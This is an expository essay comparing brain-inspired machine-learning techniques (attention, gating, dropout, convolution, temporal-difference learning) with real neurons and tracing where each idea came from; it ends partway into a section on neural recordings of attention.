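# Brain-inspired techniques in machine learning and how far they resemble the brain

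## Neurons, artificial units and what it means to borrow from the brain

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple calculating units. Researchers named these networks after the nervous system, and they have often credited the brain as the inspiration for techniques that engineers added later. Attention, gating and dropout are three of the best known. Machine attention takes a weighted average of stored vectors (lists of numbers), with weights computed from the current data. A gate multiplies a signal by a computed number, usually between 0 and 1, to control how much of it passes. Dropout removes randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network relies less on particular combinations of them.

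Published sources disagree about how much a machine-learning technique named after a brain process, or said to derive from one, has in common with that process. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) traces the attention in transformers, the network design behind current language models, to the biological study of attention. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, says that most cognitive neuroscientists would not recognise the calculation as attention. Both could be right, because an idea can come from biology even if the resulting calculation differs from the biological process. Judging the resemblance takes some knowledge of neurons and of the artificial units that engineers modelled on them.

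### The neuron

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. The human brain has about 86 billion of them and some 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Branching fibres called dendrites take in signals, the cell body combines them, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries away the result, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse called a spike. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, where an arriving spike can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter.

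The transmitter opens or closes channels in the receiving cell, and charged atoms flow through them. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Postsynaptic Potentials*, describe a neuron that rests at −60 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −40. The transmitter glutamate opens channels that pull the voltage towards 0, past the firing threshold, which excites the cell. The transmitter GABA typically opens chloride channels that pull the voltage towards −70, which inhibits it. In some cells, the chloride channels pull the voltage towards −50 instead. GABA then raises the voltage of a resting cell but still inhibits it, because it holds the voltage below −40. The same synapse would lower the voltage of a cell that other inputs had already brought to −41. Its effect depends on the state of the cell at that moment, so the synapse does not simply add or subtract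 a fixed amount.

Many spikes also fail to trigger transmitter release when they reach a synapse. Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, used a fluorescent sensor to detect glutamate release at single synapses in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. With calcium near its natural level, the average release probability (the chance that a synapse releases transmitter when a spike arrives) was 0.26, so roughly three in four spikes released nothing. Quadrupling the calcium raised the average to 0.87. At an intermediate level, individual synapses ranged from 0.17 to 0.99. Neighbouring synapses on one axon failed independently, which suggests that the failures happened by chance at each synapse and not because spikes failed to reach them.

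A single spike is all or nothing, but a series of spikes can convey graded information. Quanta Magazine gives an example from the science historian Matthew Cobb of a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches.

### The artificial unit

The artificial unit descends from the logical model of the neuron in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). The model assumes that a neuron fires fully or not at all, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short window, that the only significant delay is at synapses, that one active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, and that the wiring never changes. From these assumptions, McCulloch and Pitts proved that the behaviour of any net without loops can be described by a logical expression built from "and", "or" and "not",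 and that for any expression of a suitable kind there is a net that computes it.

Cobb calls this framework "complete rubbish" as a picture of how nervous systems are wired. McCulloch and Pitts had already conceded much of this. They knew that learning alters real nets, and they denied that their formal equivalence was "a factual explanation" of it. They argued that such details did not affect the logic. For instance, an inhibitory synapse might stop a neuron from firing altogether or only raise its threshold. They proved that a net with the second kind of inhibition can do whatever a net with the first kind can, given different wiring and timing.

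McCulloch and Pitts designed a net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels warm when touched briefly to the skin but cold when held there longer. They noted that other assumptions about the skin's receptors would lead to different nets that produce the same illusion. A net that behaves correctly may therefore still differ from the one in the nervous system, and this problem applies to every comparison between a network and a brain.

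Later units replaced the count of active synapses with a weighted sum. In the version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a smooth activation function. Take inputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, and a bias of −0.1:

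x = (0.8 × 1) + (−0.6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.5

The S-shaped function y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives an output of about 0.62. The negative weight corresponds to inhibition and the bias to the threshold. People usually interpret the output as a firing rate because it is a graded number rather than a pulse.

An artificial weight leaves out much of how a synapse works. Physiologists describe the strength of a synapse as the number of release sites multiplied by the probability of release at each site and the response to one packet of transmitter. The weight keeps only the product. For example, a synapse with one site, a release probability of 0.26 and a response of 1 delivers either 1 or nothing on any given spike, and 0.26 on average. An artificial weight of 0.26 delivers that average every time.

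Neurons and artificial units also differ in the signs of their connections. Etter (2025) points out in *The brain as a blueprint* that some neurons release excitatory transmitter and others inhibitory, a division known as Dale's principle, whereas a typical artificial unit can have positive weights onto some targets and negative weights onto others.

### Layers, training and loops

A single unit of this kind cannot compute "exclusive or", which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so the threshold is zero or more. Each input alone must make it fire, so each weight exceeds the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit fires when both inputs are on. Adding a hidden layer solves this problem. A hidden layer is a set of units between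 input and output whose outputs serve as inputs to the next layer.

Some real neurons may not need the extra layer to compute exclusive-or. Hu and colleagues describe a calcium-driven spike in the dendrites of human cortical neurons that can implement it within one branch. They note that AI relies almost exclusively on the "point neuron", which has no branches.

Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, trained artificial networks to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers. That figure is widely repeated, but it depends partly on the type of network used. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with slowly fading memory and nonlinear handling of inputs that matched the same kind of simulated neuron with a few thousand adjustable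 parameters, where the earlier network had used millions. It is safer to compare neurons using the same type of network for each. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of equal width imitated a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron at every depth tried.

Networks with hidden layers learn by backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart and colleagues popularized. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to the error. If the unit above should have produced 1, its output of 0.62 falls short by 0.38. The correction for each weight is this shortfall times the slope of the activation function at that point (0.235) times the input that came through the weight. For the first weight, this gives 0.38 × 0.235 × 1, or about 0.09. Correcting every weight and the bias in this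 way raises the output from 0.62 to 0.67. A hidden unit has no target, so the procedure multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connecting link, and adds up the results. It then repeats this step for the layer below.

Neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way mainly because of that backward step. It needs the forward weights to be available in reverse, but synapses generally carry signals in one direction. Biological plausibility, the degree to which real neurons could carry out a proposed calculation, is therefore low, and Rumelhart and colleagues themselves wrote that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Etter reviews a method called feedback alignment that sends errors back through fixed random weights and still learns surprisingly well. This weakens the objection, because exact symmetry between forward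 and backward weights may not be essential. However, engineers normally train attention, gates and dropout networks by backpropagation, so even where a finished calculation resembles something in the brain, the way the network learned its weights probably does not.

In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so activity at one moment feeds into the next and the network can retain a trace of earlier inputs. McCulloch and Pitts had already recognised that activity in a network with loops may reflect events indefinitely far in the past. To train such a network, Rumelhart and colleagues unrolled it, treating each time step as a layer with the same weights. A sequence of 100 steps becomes 100 layers, and the error signal changes size at each layer as it passes backwards. If each layer passes on nine-tenths of the signal, about 0.003 per cent of it reaches the first step.

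### Three levels at which to borrow

The neuroscientist David Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of description: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition because shoppers expect the bill not to depend on the order of the goods. Its procedure may be to add digits from the right and carry, which can be done with cogs, with transistors, or by a child with a pencil. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an earlier memo by Marr and Poggio, listed four levels because it separated the kind of mechanism an algorithm uses from the hardware that realises it, but later writers mostly kept three.

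Engineers can borrow at any of these levels. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, note that the primate visual system does not process a whole scene at once but moves from region to region. An engineer might borrow only the problem of how a system with limited capacity should choose what to process, and solve it by any means. Designers of convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, borrow a procedure. These networks filter an image and pool the results through successive layers, a scheme suggested by recordings from the mammalian visual cortex. Designers of neuromorphic systems borrow the physical mechanism and try to mimic the specifics of neural circuits.

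Hassabis and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, deliberately focus on the upper two levels, the brain's goals and algorithms. They consider the physical mechanism "less relevant" and treat biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement. By that standard, a technique doesn't need any part that works like a synapse. They also argue that finding an algorithm already in use in the brain supports its place in a general intelligence. Such a finding could equally be convergence, in which engineers and brains arrive at similar solutions independently, so it doesn't show that the engineers copied the brain.

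Many claims of inspiration describe only what a process achieves, not how cells and synapses achieve it, so they fall short of even the level of procedure. Descriptions this general can fit very different mechanisms. A turnstile and a chloride channel, for example, both let some things through and keep others out. Dropout has been linked to two different events in different parts of the cell, both of which can be described as "random silence". Hassabis and colleagues connect it to the irregular firing of neurons, while The Transmitter lists it under synaptic failure.

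Whether anyone should mind depends on whether the missing mechanism changes what the procedure can do. Beniaguev argues that details of the single neuron have consequences for whole circuits, in which case an engineer who discards them may be discarding part of the algorithm. Against that, extra detail costs computing power, and an engineer needs a reason to pay for it. No general principle decides the matter, and each kind of evidence reaches only part of it:

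- Original papers and their authors' recollections can show where an idea came from, though not how closely the result resembles its source.
- Physiological measurements, set beside the calculation, can show which steps the two share and which the technique leaves out.
- Experiments that restore an omitted detail can show whether it helps on the tasks tried, especially with an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed.
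- Circuit models can show that neurons could carry out a calculation, which is some way short of showing that they do.
- Brain recordings can show whether real activity fits the calculation, although a different procedure may produce the same activity.
- Trials of neuroscience's own methods on systems that people already understand can show whether those methods would pick out the details that matter.

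## What the original papers and their authors say about where the ideas came from

Hassabis and colleagues believe that AI researchers have often drawn on neuroscience, "sometimes without explicit acknowledgment", and they count attention and dropout among the examples. The inventors of these techniques published their reasons at the time, and some retold the story years later. Most of the reasons concern engineering. Attention was meant to help a translation network handle long sentences, and gating was meant to keep error signals from fading during training. Dropout has a more mixed history, because the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who first had the idea, remembers that it started with a conversation about the brain. Convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning have better-documented roots in biology, although both also depend on ideas from outside it.

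How much credit neuroscience deserves also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Hassabis and colleagues include every discipline that studies the brain or the behaviour it generates, including psychology. Someone who counts only findings about cells and circuits will give neuroscience much less credit.

### Attention and the translation bottleneck

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the form of machine attention that today's language models developed from. In translation networks of the time, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector, which was the same size however long the sentence was, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the fixed size was why translations got worse as sentences got longer. Their network kept a separate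 vector for every source word, and its decoder computed a new weighted average of these vectors before writing each word of the translation.

Their experiments tested that suspicion. If the bottleneck was causing the problem, removing it should help most with long sentences, and it did. On BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations, the older design scored 17.8 and the new one 26.8 when both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the new network scored 21.5. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients and ended with "based on his status as a health care worker". The older network translated that phrase into the French for "based on his state of health", while the new network translated it correctly.

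The earlier work that Bahdanau and colleagues discuss is also engineering. Translation researchers already used the word "alignment" for matching each word of a translation to the source words it came from, and the 2014 paper presents its weights as a "soft" alignment that a network can learn. The most similar earlier system they name is one Alex Graves built in 2013 to generate handwriting from text. Graves's system could only move forwards through the text, which made it unsuitable for translation because languages order their words differently. Bahdanau and colleagues cite no neuroscience. They use the word "attention" in a short passage of the method section, where they say that the weights "intuitively" give the decoder a mechanism of attention.

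Bahdanau later gave a more personal account, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He again credits the bottleneck, but also recalls translation exercises at school and how a translator's gaze shifts between the original sentence and the translation. The idea does owe something to human behaviour, though not much, and noticing where your eyes go requires no knowledge of neuroscience. Bahdanau took from the memory only the idea of looking back at the part of the source needed at that moment, which doesn't require a weighted average or any particular way of computing the weights.

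Bahdanau also recalled that Yoshua Bengio, the senior author, supplied the name "attention" late in the writing and put it in the conclusion. In the version the three released in September 2014, the word appears in the method section but not in the conclusion. This small error doesn't cast doubt on the rest of his account, but it shows that the details of a ten-year-old memory can be wrong. If Bahdanau is right about the order of events, the mechanism was finished before it had a psychological name.

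Hassabis and colleagues write that neuroscientists had begun to study how attention can turn inwards, towards the contents of memory, and that this idea "has also inspired work in AI". Their examples include the translation network, but the only source they cite for that example is the 2014 paper, in which Bahdanau and colleagues describe no such inspiration.

Their case is much better for image recognition. Larochelle and Hinton in 2010, and Mnih and colleagues in 2014, built models that take a "glimpse" of one part of a picture, update an internal state and then choose where to look next. The model by Mnih and colleagues samples each location at several resolutions, as a retina does. Glimpse models also resemble biological attention, the brain's selective control of limited processing, in their purpose, because they save computation by not processing most of a large image. Hassabis and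 colleagues report that the 2014 model could ignore irrelevant objects in a cluttered scene.

Unlike the glimpse models, the translation network does not save computation. It computes a weight for every source word each time it writes a word, so a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation needs 900 weights. Bahdanau and colleagues called this a drawback, tolerable only because most sentences are short. They were trying to preserve information that the older design lost, whereas the glimpse models are designed to discard most of their input.

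The 2014 paper by Bahdanau and colleagues cites neither of the glimpse models, so it does not document a link from eye movements through those models to the attention in language models. Such a link would support the view of Hu and colleagues that transformer attention goes back to the biological study of attention. The link is plausible because Bahdanau and colleagues could easily have known about the glimpse models. Hinton and Bengio both belonged to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and researchers pass on ideas in conversation that they never cite.

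### Gates and the fading error signal

Even Hassabis and colleagues make a weaker claim about gating. They see "close parallels" between the best-known gated network and earlier networks inspired by neuroscience, but they do not say that anyone took the gates from the brain.

That network is long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed to stop error signals from fading in networks with loops and described in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). Hochreiter had analysed the cause in a 1991 thesis. Each step back in time multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. The slope of the usual S-shaped function never exceeds 0.25, so in a single unit that feeds back to itself, the signal shrinks whenever the weight is below 4. With a weight of 2, less than a millionth of the signal survives 20 steps. Larger weights generally do not help,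 because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

To keep the signal from shrinking or growing, the weight times the slope must be exactly 1. A unit meets this condition when its output equals its input and it feeds back to itself with a weight of 1. Without new input, such a unit holds its value indefinitely, which is useful for memory but creates a problem. The same incoming weight must let in input worth storing and keep out irrelevant input that arrives later, so training pulls it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, because it must deliver the stored value at the right moment and keep it from disturbing other units the rest of the time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added an input gate and an output gate to resolve these conflicts.

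So the gates dealt with a problem created by the solution to fading signals. Every step of this reasoning concerns training by error signals that travel backwards, the part of neural networks that neuroscientists find least plausible in brains. This reason for the gates is therefore unlikely to have come from physiology, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber don't appeal to the brain in their introduction, method, discussion or conclusion.

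Hochreiter and Schmidhuber judged LSTM by whether it could learn across long delays. In one task the network saw one of two symbols, then a fixed run of other symbols, and then had to predict a repeat of the first. A standard recurrent network learned this in at best about 78 per cent of trials when the delay was 4 steps, and in none when it was 10. LSTM learned it every time with a delay of 100. For this task they gave LSTM an input gate but no output gate, because nothing required the stored value to stay hidden. They would have had less reason to leave out the output gate if they had been copying a circuit in the brain.

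Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also acknowledged that earlier engineers, including Watrous and Kuhn in 1992, had used multiplying units in recurrent networks, and they explained how their own units differed.

Neuroscience may still have contributed indirectly. Hassabis and colleagues describe the recurrent networks of Jeffrey Elman and others as "directly inspired by neuroscience". Hochreiter and Schmidhuber list Elman's approach among several that suffer from fading error signals. If the attribution to neuroscience is right, LSTM inherited its loops from work rooted in the study of the brain. Its gates came from an effort to correct that work's flaws.

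Researchers gave the same reason for later designs. Bahdanau and colleagues built their translation network from a newer gated unit that Cho and others had proposed earlier in 2014. They said the unit was useful because it provides paths along which "the product of derivatives is close to 1". This is Hochreiter's condition, and they cited his 1991 thesis.

### The conflict over dropout

Hassabis and colleagues write that dropout was motivated by the randomness of biological systems in which neurons "fire with Poisson-like statistics", meaning that spikes arrive at irregular and apparently random times. They cite the paper that introduced dropout, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012).

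Hinton and colleagues present dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a large network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, and their paper doesn't mention the random firing of neurons. They attribute part of overfitting to co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with several other specific units. Dropout discourages this by removing each hidden unit with probability one half on every training example. They also give a statistical justification. Averaging the predictions of many different networks usually reduces errors, but training many networks takes a lot of computation. A network with N hidden units contains 2^N possible subsets of those units, over a million for just 20 units. Dropout trains a different subset on almost every example, and all the subsets share weights.

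In their last paragraph, Hinton and colleagues compare dropout to evolution rather than to the brain, pointing out "an intriguing similarity" with a recent theory of sex by Livnat, Papadimitriou and Feldman. Sexual reproduction splits up sets of genes that work well together, which looks like a bad way to produce fit offspring. According to the theory, sex favours genes that are useful alongside many different partners, and such genes are more robust when conditions change.

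In the appendix, Hinton and colleagues call their pooling layers, which summarise the activity of neighbouring units, analogues of the "complex cells" in the visual cortex of mammals. Their networks also divide each unit's activity by a quantity that grows with the activity of units in neighbouring filter banks, which they describe as a form of the lateral inhibition found in real neurons. They mention the brain for these two components but not for dropout, the subject of the paper. This counts against the claim that random firing was the motive for dropout.

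*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) opens its "Motivation" section with the theory about the role of sex in evolution, which had been a closing remark in 2012. It adds a comparison with conspiracies, in which ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts, at least when circumstances keep changing. The section does not mention random firing either.

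*Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016) reproduces the fullest account of how dropout came about, which Hinton gave on Reddit in August 2016. He recalled that in about 2004 the statistician Radford Neal suggested that the brain might be big because it was learning a large collection of models. Hinton thought this wasteful, since each model would have to invent the same features separately. He then realised that the "models" could be different subsets of active neurons in one network, which "might explain why randomness in spiking was helpful". Soon afterwards he noticed that the tellers at his bank kept changing, and guessed that the bank moved them around because they would have to cooperate to commit fraud. He thought that removing random neurons on each example might prevent "conspiracies" in the same way. He tried the idea "rather sloppily" in 2004, found it no better than the usual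 penalty on large weights, and forgot about it. In 2011 he heard Papadimitriou give a talk on sexual reproduction, recognised the same abstract idea and went back to it with his students.

The publications support much of this. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues thanked Neal for helpful discussions and cited the theory that Papadimitriou had helped to write. The 2014 paper's comparison with conspiracies seems to be the bank teller story with the bank left out. But the publications omit the connection to the brain. The 2012 paper keeps the idea of combining many models as a point about statistics, without Neal's suggestion about why brains are large.

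This partly vindicates Hassabis and colleagues. The paper they cited does not support them, but they were right that thinking about the brain played a part in the invention. They overstate that part when they describe random firing as the motivation. By Hinton's account, the idea began with speculation about why the brain is so big, and random spiking was something it might explain. No measurement of real neurons led to the design.

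In his talks at the time, Hinton also used machine learning to explain biology. In the abstract of his lecture *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2012), he wrote that advances in machine learning "cast new light on two puzzling biological phenomena", random spikes and sexual reproduction. He paired dropout with sex and credited the insight about spikes to a "closely related" advance. Another talk that year was titled *A computational principle that explains sex, the brain, and sparse coding*. In a later O'Reilly interview, *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton suggested that neurons might spike in order to be noisy, then added "but we don't know".

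The stories about the bank, the theory of sex and the brain may each explain the idea of removing units at random, but none explains why dropout worked in 2012 when it had not in 2004. Hinton says only "tried harder". The 2012 version included a cap on the total size of the weights coming into each unit, which has no part in any of the stories. The cap replaced the usual penalty on large weights and let training begin with very large steps. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout of hidden units together with the cap cut this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well cut it to about 110. Srivastava and colleagues later measured the cap separately and found that it reduced one dropout network's error rate on the same digits from 1.25 to 1.06 per cent.

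Srivastava and colleagues also say that dropout extends an earlier machine learning technique, the denoising autoencoder, in which a network learns to reconstruct clean data from inputs with added noise. They moved the noise from the inputs to the hidden units. A reader who knew only that paper could fully explain how dropout came from an earlier engineering method without mentioning biology or the bank.

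### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

The biological origin of convolutional networks is much clearer. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells they called simple respond to light in one small region of the visual field, where light in one area typically excites the cell and light in an adjacent area inhibits it. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising patterns, on their findings. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten digits, and networks developed from it came to dominate image recognition.

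Fukushima's design also assumed a uniformity that Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradict. In a convolutional layer, all the units in a bank apply the same filter, each at its own position in the image, so their receptive fields (the regions they respond to) are shifted copies of one another. The cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded had receptive fields of different shapes. Some had long, narrow centres with broad flanks, and others had wide centres with slit-shaped flanks. In many, the two flanks differed in size and shape, and some had only two regions side by side. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The cells also differed in which eye could drive them, with 36 responding to one eye only and 9 to either.

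Some of this variety is systematic, not biological noise around a common template that an engineer may reasonably smooth away. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that receptive fields get larger with distance from the fovea, the small central area of sharpest vision, so a cell that responds to the periphery of a scene is not a shifted copy of one that responds to the middle.

The assumption is also a large part of why the networks are practical. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, has 64 × 75 = 4,800 weights if it shares those filters across every position of a 32 by 32 image. If every position had its own filters, it would have about 4.9 million. A network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples and has less room to overfit. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues justified sharing on the grounds that the same kinds of structure can appear anywhere in a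 photograph, a reason that doesn't depend on how the cortex works.

The same paper shows that sharing is a convenience that engineers can sometimes drop. For a test on small colour images, Hinton and colleagues added a layer in which each position had its own filters. This required many more weights, which they could use because dropout limited overfitting. The change took the network a little closer to the variety that Hubel and Wiesel had recorded, although matching the cortex was not the reason they gave.

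Local filters, pooling and a hierarchy of layers are the main borrowings here, and there is no serious dispute that they go back to the physiology. But physiological accuracy is not why the networks succeeded. An engineer who copied the recorded cells faithfully would have had to give up weight sharing, and with it much of the networks' advantage.

### Temporal-difference learning and animal conditioning

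Temporal-difference learning is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. It developed alongside research on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts food. Hassabis and colleagues call the two "inextricably intertwined" and single out second-order conditioning. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it will also learn to respond to a light that comes before the tone, even if it never gets food on those trials.

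The method produces this effect by comparing successive predictions instead of waiting for the final outcome. In its simplest form, the error at each moment is:

error = reward now + prediction for the next moment − present prediction

Suppose training has given the tone a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and each error changes a prediction by a tenth of the error. When the tone follows the light, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises to 0.1. No food follows the tone, so the error there is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the tone's value falls to 0.9. A rule that compared each prediction only with the food would have left the light's value at 0.

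The publication dates cast some doubt on the idea that conditioning experiments inspired the temporal-difference algorithm. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, published a major paper on conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on it in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the algorithm. In between, Sutton and Barto had worked out the problem of learning from delayed rewards, and Sutton had set out the algorithm's logic in 1988. If the experiments had been enough to suggest the algorithm, it would probably have appeared in the 1981 paper.

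A gap of several years shows that the conditioning data were not sufficient, but they may still have been necessary. Sutton and Barto wanted both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn, and they kept checking their algorithms against conditioning experiments. A researcher with no interest in animals might have settled for a rule that didn't have to account for the light and the tone. The conditioning work gave Sutton and Barto a problem and facts that any answer had to fit, but they found the answer by thinking about the problem in the abstract.

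Most of this debt is to psychology. Sutton and Barto followed some neuroscience, including Eric Kandel's studies of habituation, and considered whether neurons could carry out their learning rules. But the experiments that mattered most recorded animals' behaviour, and the well-known link with the brain chemical dopamine came later. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience broadly enough to count temporal-difference learning as one of its successes. Under a narrow definition, it is something that engineers and psychologists found and neuroscientists later recognised in the brain.

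### What citations, names and memories leave out

Counting references to measure the influence of neuroscience avoids relying on what inventors remember, but it can miss resemblances that a paper states openly. The 2012 dropout paper by Hinton and colleagues mentions complex cells and lateral inhibition but cites no physiological study for either. Its 19 references include one paper on evolution and none on neuroscience. A count would also miss the conversation with Neal that Hinton later described as the beginning of the whole idea.

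Citation counts can also overstate the influence of neuroscience. A paper may cite neuroscience in its first paragraph without drawing on it, and a review may cite a paper for something it does not contain, as Hassabis and colleagues did with dropout. Counts across thousands of papers could still show whether the two fields are drifting apart, but they cannot establish where any one technique came from.

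A technique's name is even weaker evidence of where the idea came from. Bahdanau and colleagues described the same calculation of weights as an alignment (a term from translation research), a soft search and attention, and they named the network RNNsearch. "Attention" is the name that lasted. If "search" had lasted instead, the calculation would be the same, but people would probably look for its origins in information retrieval, and few would ask whether it resembles anything in the visual cortex.

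LSTM has a similar problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain "short-term memory" as the current activity of a network and "long-term memory" as its slowly changing weights. The name "long short-term memory" fits their network because it holds activity for longer than usual. Readers may take the name as a comparison with human memory, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not make that comparison in their argument for the gates. In the 2012 dropout paper, Hinton and colleagues mostly write of "hidden units" and "feature detectors", though they use "neuron" in the abstract and in an appendix. On Reddit, Hinton later described the technique as "randomly removing a different subset of neurons", which can sound like a statement about brains. Such borrowed words make a common origin seem more likely than the evidence warrants, especially to readers who see the word before the calculation.

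First-hand recollections have different weaknesses. Bahdanau and Hinton both described events about a decade after they happened, when their techniques were already famous and a good origin story was welcome. Hinton admits that Papadimitriou may not have put the point about sex "quite like that, but that's what I heard". People also tend to remember the moment an idea seemed to arrive and forget the reading and conversation that prepared them for it. Hinton's memory of the bank tellers can be accurate and still leave out most of what prepared him to connect staff rotation with neural networks.

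Some of that preparation certainly involved the brain. In an interview that VoiceTube transcribed, Hinton said of neural networks in general that the idea "was designed to be like how the brain works", with learning as a change in the strength of connections. Every technique in this history was an addition to networks of that kind, so all of them derive indirectly from an idea about the brain. But that cannot be the reason to call attention or dropout brain-inspired, because it applies equally to any other change to a neural network.

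A more specific influence could have gone unrecorded. Someone who had spent years among people who talked about gaze, noise and memory might come up with an idea like selective looking without noticing where it came from. Hassabis and colleagues say that insights from neuroscience often entered AI "in an unspoken way". The absence of a citation neither supports nor refutes this claim, which needs other evidence, such as drafts, letters or the testimony of colleagues. Hinton has given such testimony for dropout. For attention, the testimony traces the idea to a school exercise, and for gates, the published reasoning is based on the arithmetic of fading errors.

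## Attention: the calculation compared with measurements from the brain

Machine attention is a short formula, which can be compared with decades of recordings from neurons in animals attending to something. In both machine and brain attention, items compete, so when one gains influence, others lose it. The two differ in where control comes from, which resource is scarce, how the process runs in time, what it changes and how it is learned.

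### The calculation in machine attention

In the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, the decoder has a state, a vector that summarises the translation so far. Before writing each word, the network gives the stored vector for each source word a score for how well it matches this state. A small network with one hidden layer computes the score:

score = v · tanh(Ws + Uh)

Here s is the decoder's state, h is a stored vector, W and U are tables of learned weights, v is a learned vector, and tanh is an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1.

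The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then multiplies each stored vector by its weight and adds up the results. For the stored vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted average is about (0.76, 0.33).

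The weights always add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. If the second score rose from 1 to 2, the first weight would drop from 0.67 to 0.47, although its own score had not changed. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0.

Bahdanau and colleagues averaged the words instead of picking the best one, partly because the translation of one word can depend on another. For example, their network translated "the man" as "l'homme", and the decoder needed information from both English words to choose among le, la, les and l'. An average also changes smoothly as the scores change, which lets backpropagation train the scoring network together with the rest of the model.

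Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent loops and introduced the transformer, which relies on attention to relate the parts of a text to one another. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each attention layer, it multiplies a token's vector by three tables of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key (multiply matching entries and add the results), divided by the square root of the key's length. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For all the tokens at once:

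Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. For a query of (2, 2, 0, 0) and keys of (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which produce the same weights as before.

The division matters because long vectors tend to have large dot products. If the entries are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has a standard deviation of 8. If two scores differ by 8, softmax gives the higher one a weight of 0.9997. Softmax is so flat at that point that training hardly changes anything. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the weight to 0.73.

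The original transformer ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each attention layer, because a single average blurs information from different places. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In the layers that connect the decoder to the source sentence, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, much as in the 2014 network. As the decoder generates text, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights 0. The attention formula does not depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position.

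### What attention does to neurons

In a typical experiment on spatial attention, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a cue shows where an important stimulus is likely to appear. The eyes stay still, so the image on the retina is the same wherever the monkey attends, and researchers can attribute any difference in neural response to attention.

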